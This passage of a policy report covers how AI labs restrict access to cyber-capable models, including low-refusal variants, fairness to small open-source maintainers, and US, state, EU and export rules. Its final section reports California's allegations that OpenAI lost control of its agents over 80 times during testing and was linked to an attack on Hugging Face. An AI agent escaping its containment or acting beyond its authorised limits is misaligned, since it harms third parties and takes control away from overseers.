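A company can use different methods for different models. Supporters of a strategy called differential access, which aims to give defenders more of AI's security skills than attackers get, recommend choosing among three approaches according to how dangerous those skills are:

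| Approach | When its supporters recommend it | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | The skills are modest, or open models already match them | Potentially everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage access | The risk is medium or fairly high | Vetted defenders, usually in tiers | Checks that are complex to run and slow honest users down |
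| Deny by default | The risk is extreme, for instance if small criminal groups would gain the abilities of a state | A select few | Defenders may be unprepared if an enemy gets a similar model |

They use a model's skill as a stand-in for its risk, on a scale from no skill to that of a well-resourced state. A model's highest score in any area should decide how it is released, so a model that excels at writing exploits needs tight control even if it is bad at everything else. But safeguards can lower the level used for this decision, which is roughly how OpenAI can offer Astra to the public while restricting GPT-6 Cyber, although the two have similar skills.

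OpenAI's tiers are a clear case of managed access, whereas Glasswing began much closer to denial by default. Both should loosen as open models improve. Within two months, GLM-5.3 nearly matched the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber at reproducing known flaws. By this reasoning, the case for restricting that variant is weaker than it was in June, but some case remains because one test of known flaws doesn't cover everything the variant can do.

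### Big companies first?

Any restriction on access raises a question of fairness. A large software company has a security team, a legal department and a login system that meets the provider's requirements, while a project that much of the internet relies on may have one unpaid maintainer. Anthropic required each organisation in the June expansion to meet security standards, and OpenAI would generally let such a maintainer apply only for Daybreak Blue.

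One argument for giving large companies access first is that they can protect their accounts better and their fixes reach more people. Supporters of differential access agree and would give the most permissive access to major software makers and security suppliers. They also warn that this approach could widen the gap between rich and poor organisations. Schools and water utilities are attractive targets with little money for security, so the suppliers given early access should include those that protect such organisations.

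The unfairness is greatest when a company uses a restricted model to find flaws in a volunteer's code. The volunteer gets many urgent reports but can't use the model that produced them to check the repairs. The patches OpenAI proposed for Linux reduced this problem.

Anthropic has also committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models under Glasswing and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. OpenAI promised $10 million in credits for defensive work when it launched trusted access in February. Small projects also have indirect access through the Linux Foundation, a Glasswing partner that can run the model on their behalf.

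Credits pay for more searching for flaws, but the bottleneck is fixing them. The donations could pay for some of the fixes, but they are worth a twenty-fifth as much as Anthropic's credits. There appear to be no public figures on how many small projects have got access to these models or how long they waited, so it is hard to tell how well the companies' efforts are working.

### Outside testing and the White House

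No rule in force in December 2026 appears to mention models trained to refuse less. Several rules apply to the underlying model regardless of what it refuses, and a few could treat a variant of that model as new.

AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing bodies, can report weaknesses but can't forbid a release. They often disable a model's safeguards for testing, so their results are a better guide to what a variant that refuses less could do than tests of the public version. TechInformed reports that the NCSC advises organisations to decide, before connecting an AI agent to real systems, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it. A security firm should do this before it runs GPT-6 Cyber.

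In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking skills and to set a threshold for "covered frontier models" (Executive Order 14409, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Developers may then give the government early access to those models for up to 30 days, but they don't have to (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

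The threshold depends on a model's skill. If it works like OpenAI's own ratings, retraining a covered model to refuse less would not change its status. The order's provision on early access is more relevant, because the main safety decision for a permissive variant is who gets to use it. According to Mondaq, developers can work with the government to choose "trusted partners" for that access. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) report that the order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws.

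The government finished the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown. Conner also calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system, although it is officially voluntary. If developers feel unable to opt out, the NSA may have more influence over these releases than the order suggests, but outsiders can't verify that while the framework is secret.

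### State laws, Europe and export controls

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. A variant retrained to accept requests that its base model nearly always refuses seems to count as substantially modified, even if only approved customers can use it. Relaxing the classifiers around an unchanged model probably doesn't count, but the law doesn't define "substantially". Developers must disclose these deployments but don't need permission for them under the law.

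New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require developers to publish frameworks, but it will give them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 too. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, and an auditor could check whether OpenAI follows its own rules for permissive variants. But neither law targets how often a model refuses, and neither requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a variant.

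The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to protect the models against theft. European Commission guidelines treat further training by the developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so OpenAI can't avoid these duties by renaming a variant. OpenAI has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which covers the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The code's examples of safeguards include training a model to refuse and limiting access to vetted users. A permissive variant gives up much of the refusal training and relies on limiting access, which the code seems to allow if the company can show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

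Export controls might apply differently to a variant than to its base model. Since 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which more than 40 countries coordinate such controls, has covered software "specially designed or modified" to generate, control or deliver intrusion software. Astra is a general model, so that wording probably doesn't cover it. It might cover a model retrained to write exploits, though there appears to be no public ruling. The question would matter most if OpenAI installed the weights abroad, because American regulators have generally not treated the use of hosted software as an export of the software.

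When the United States proposed its version of these controls in 2015, security researchers objected that it would restrict ordinary testing tools and the reporting of flaws. The government then asked its partners for narrower wording, and the American rules that took effect in 2022 have a broad exception for defensive work. A law on permissive variants would need a similar exception, and lawmakers would have the same difficulty defining who counts as a defender.

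### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office of more than 80 occasions when the company lost control of its agents during testing (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

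The state relies on laws that are not specific to AI. It accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly for misleading the public about safety, and of creating a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from them. He is also asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted only the 80 incidents, the penalties would total about $200,000, but it could count violations in other ways. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

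OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and to its stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The suit concerns models that OpenAI was training and testing, so it doesn't directly challenge the sale of permissive variants to vetted customers. It comes close in alleging that OpenAI safeguards its public models but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" during its experiments and training runs. Developers and government testers need to remove safeguards to measure a model's full skill, so a ruling that removing refusals is itself unreasonable could threaten both safety testing and permissive variants. A ruling that OpenAI should have isolated its agents better wouldn't affect the variants, but it could make the company responsible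 for containing a model whenever it removes the safeguards.
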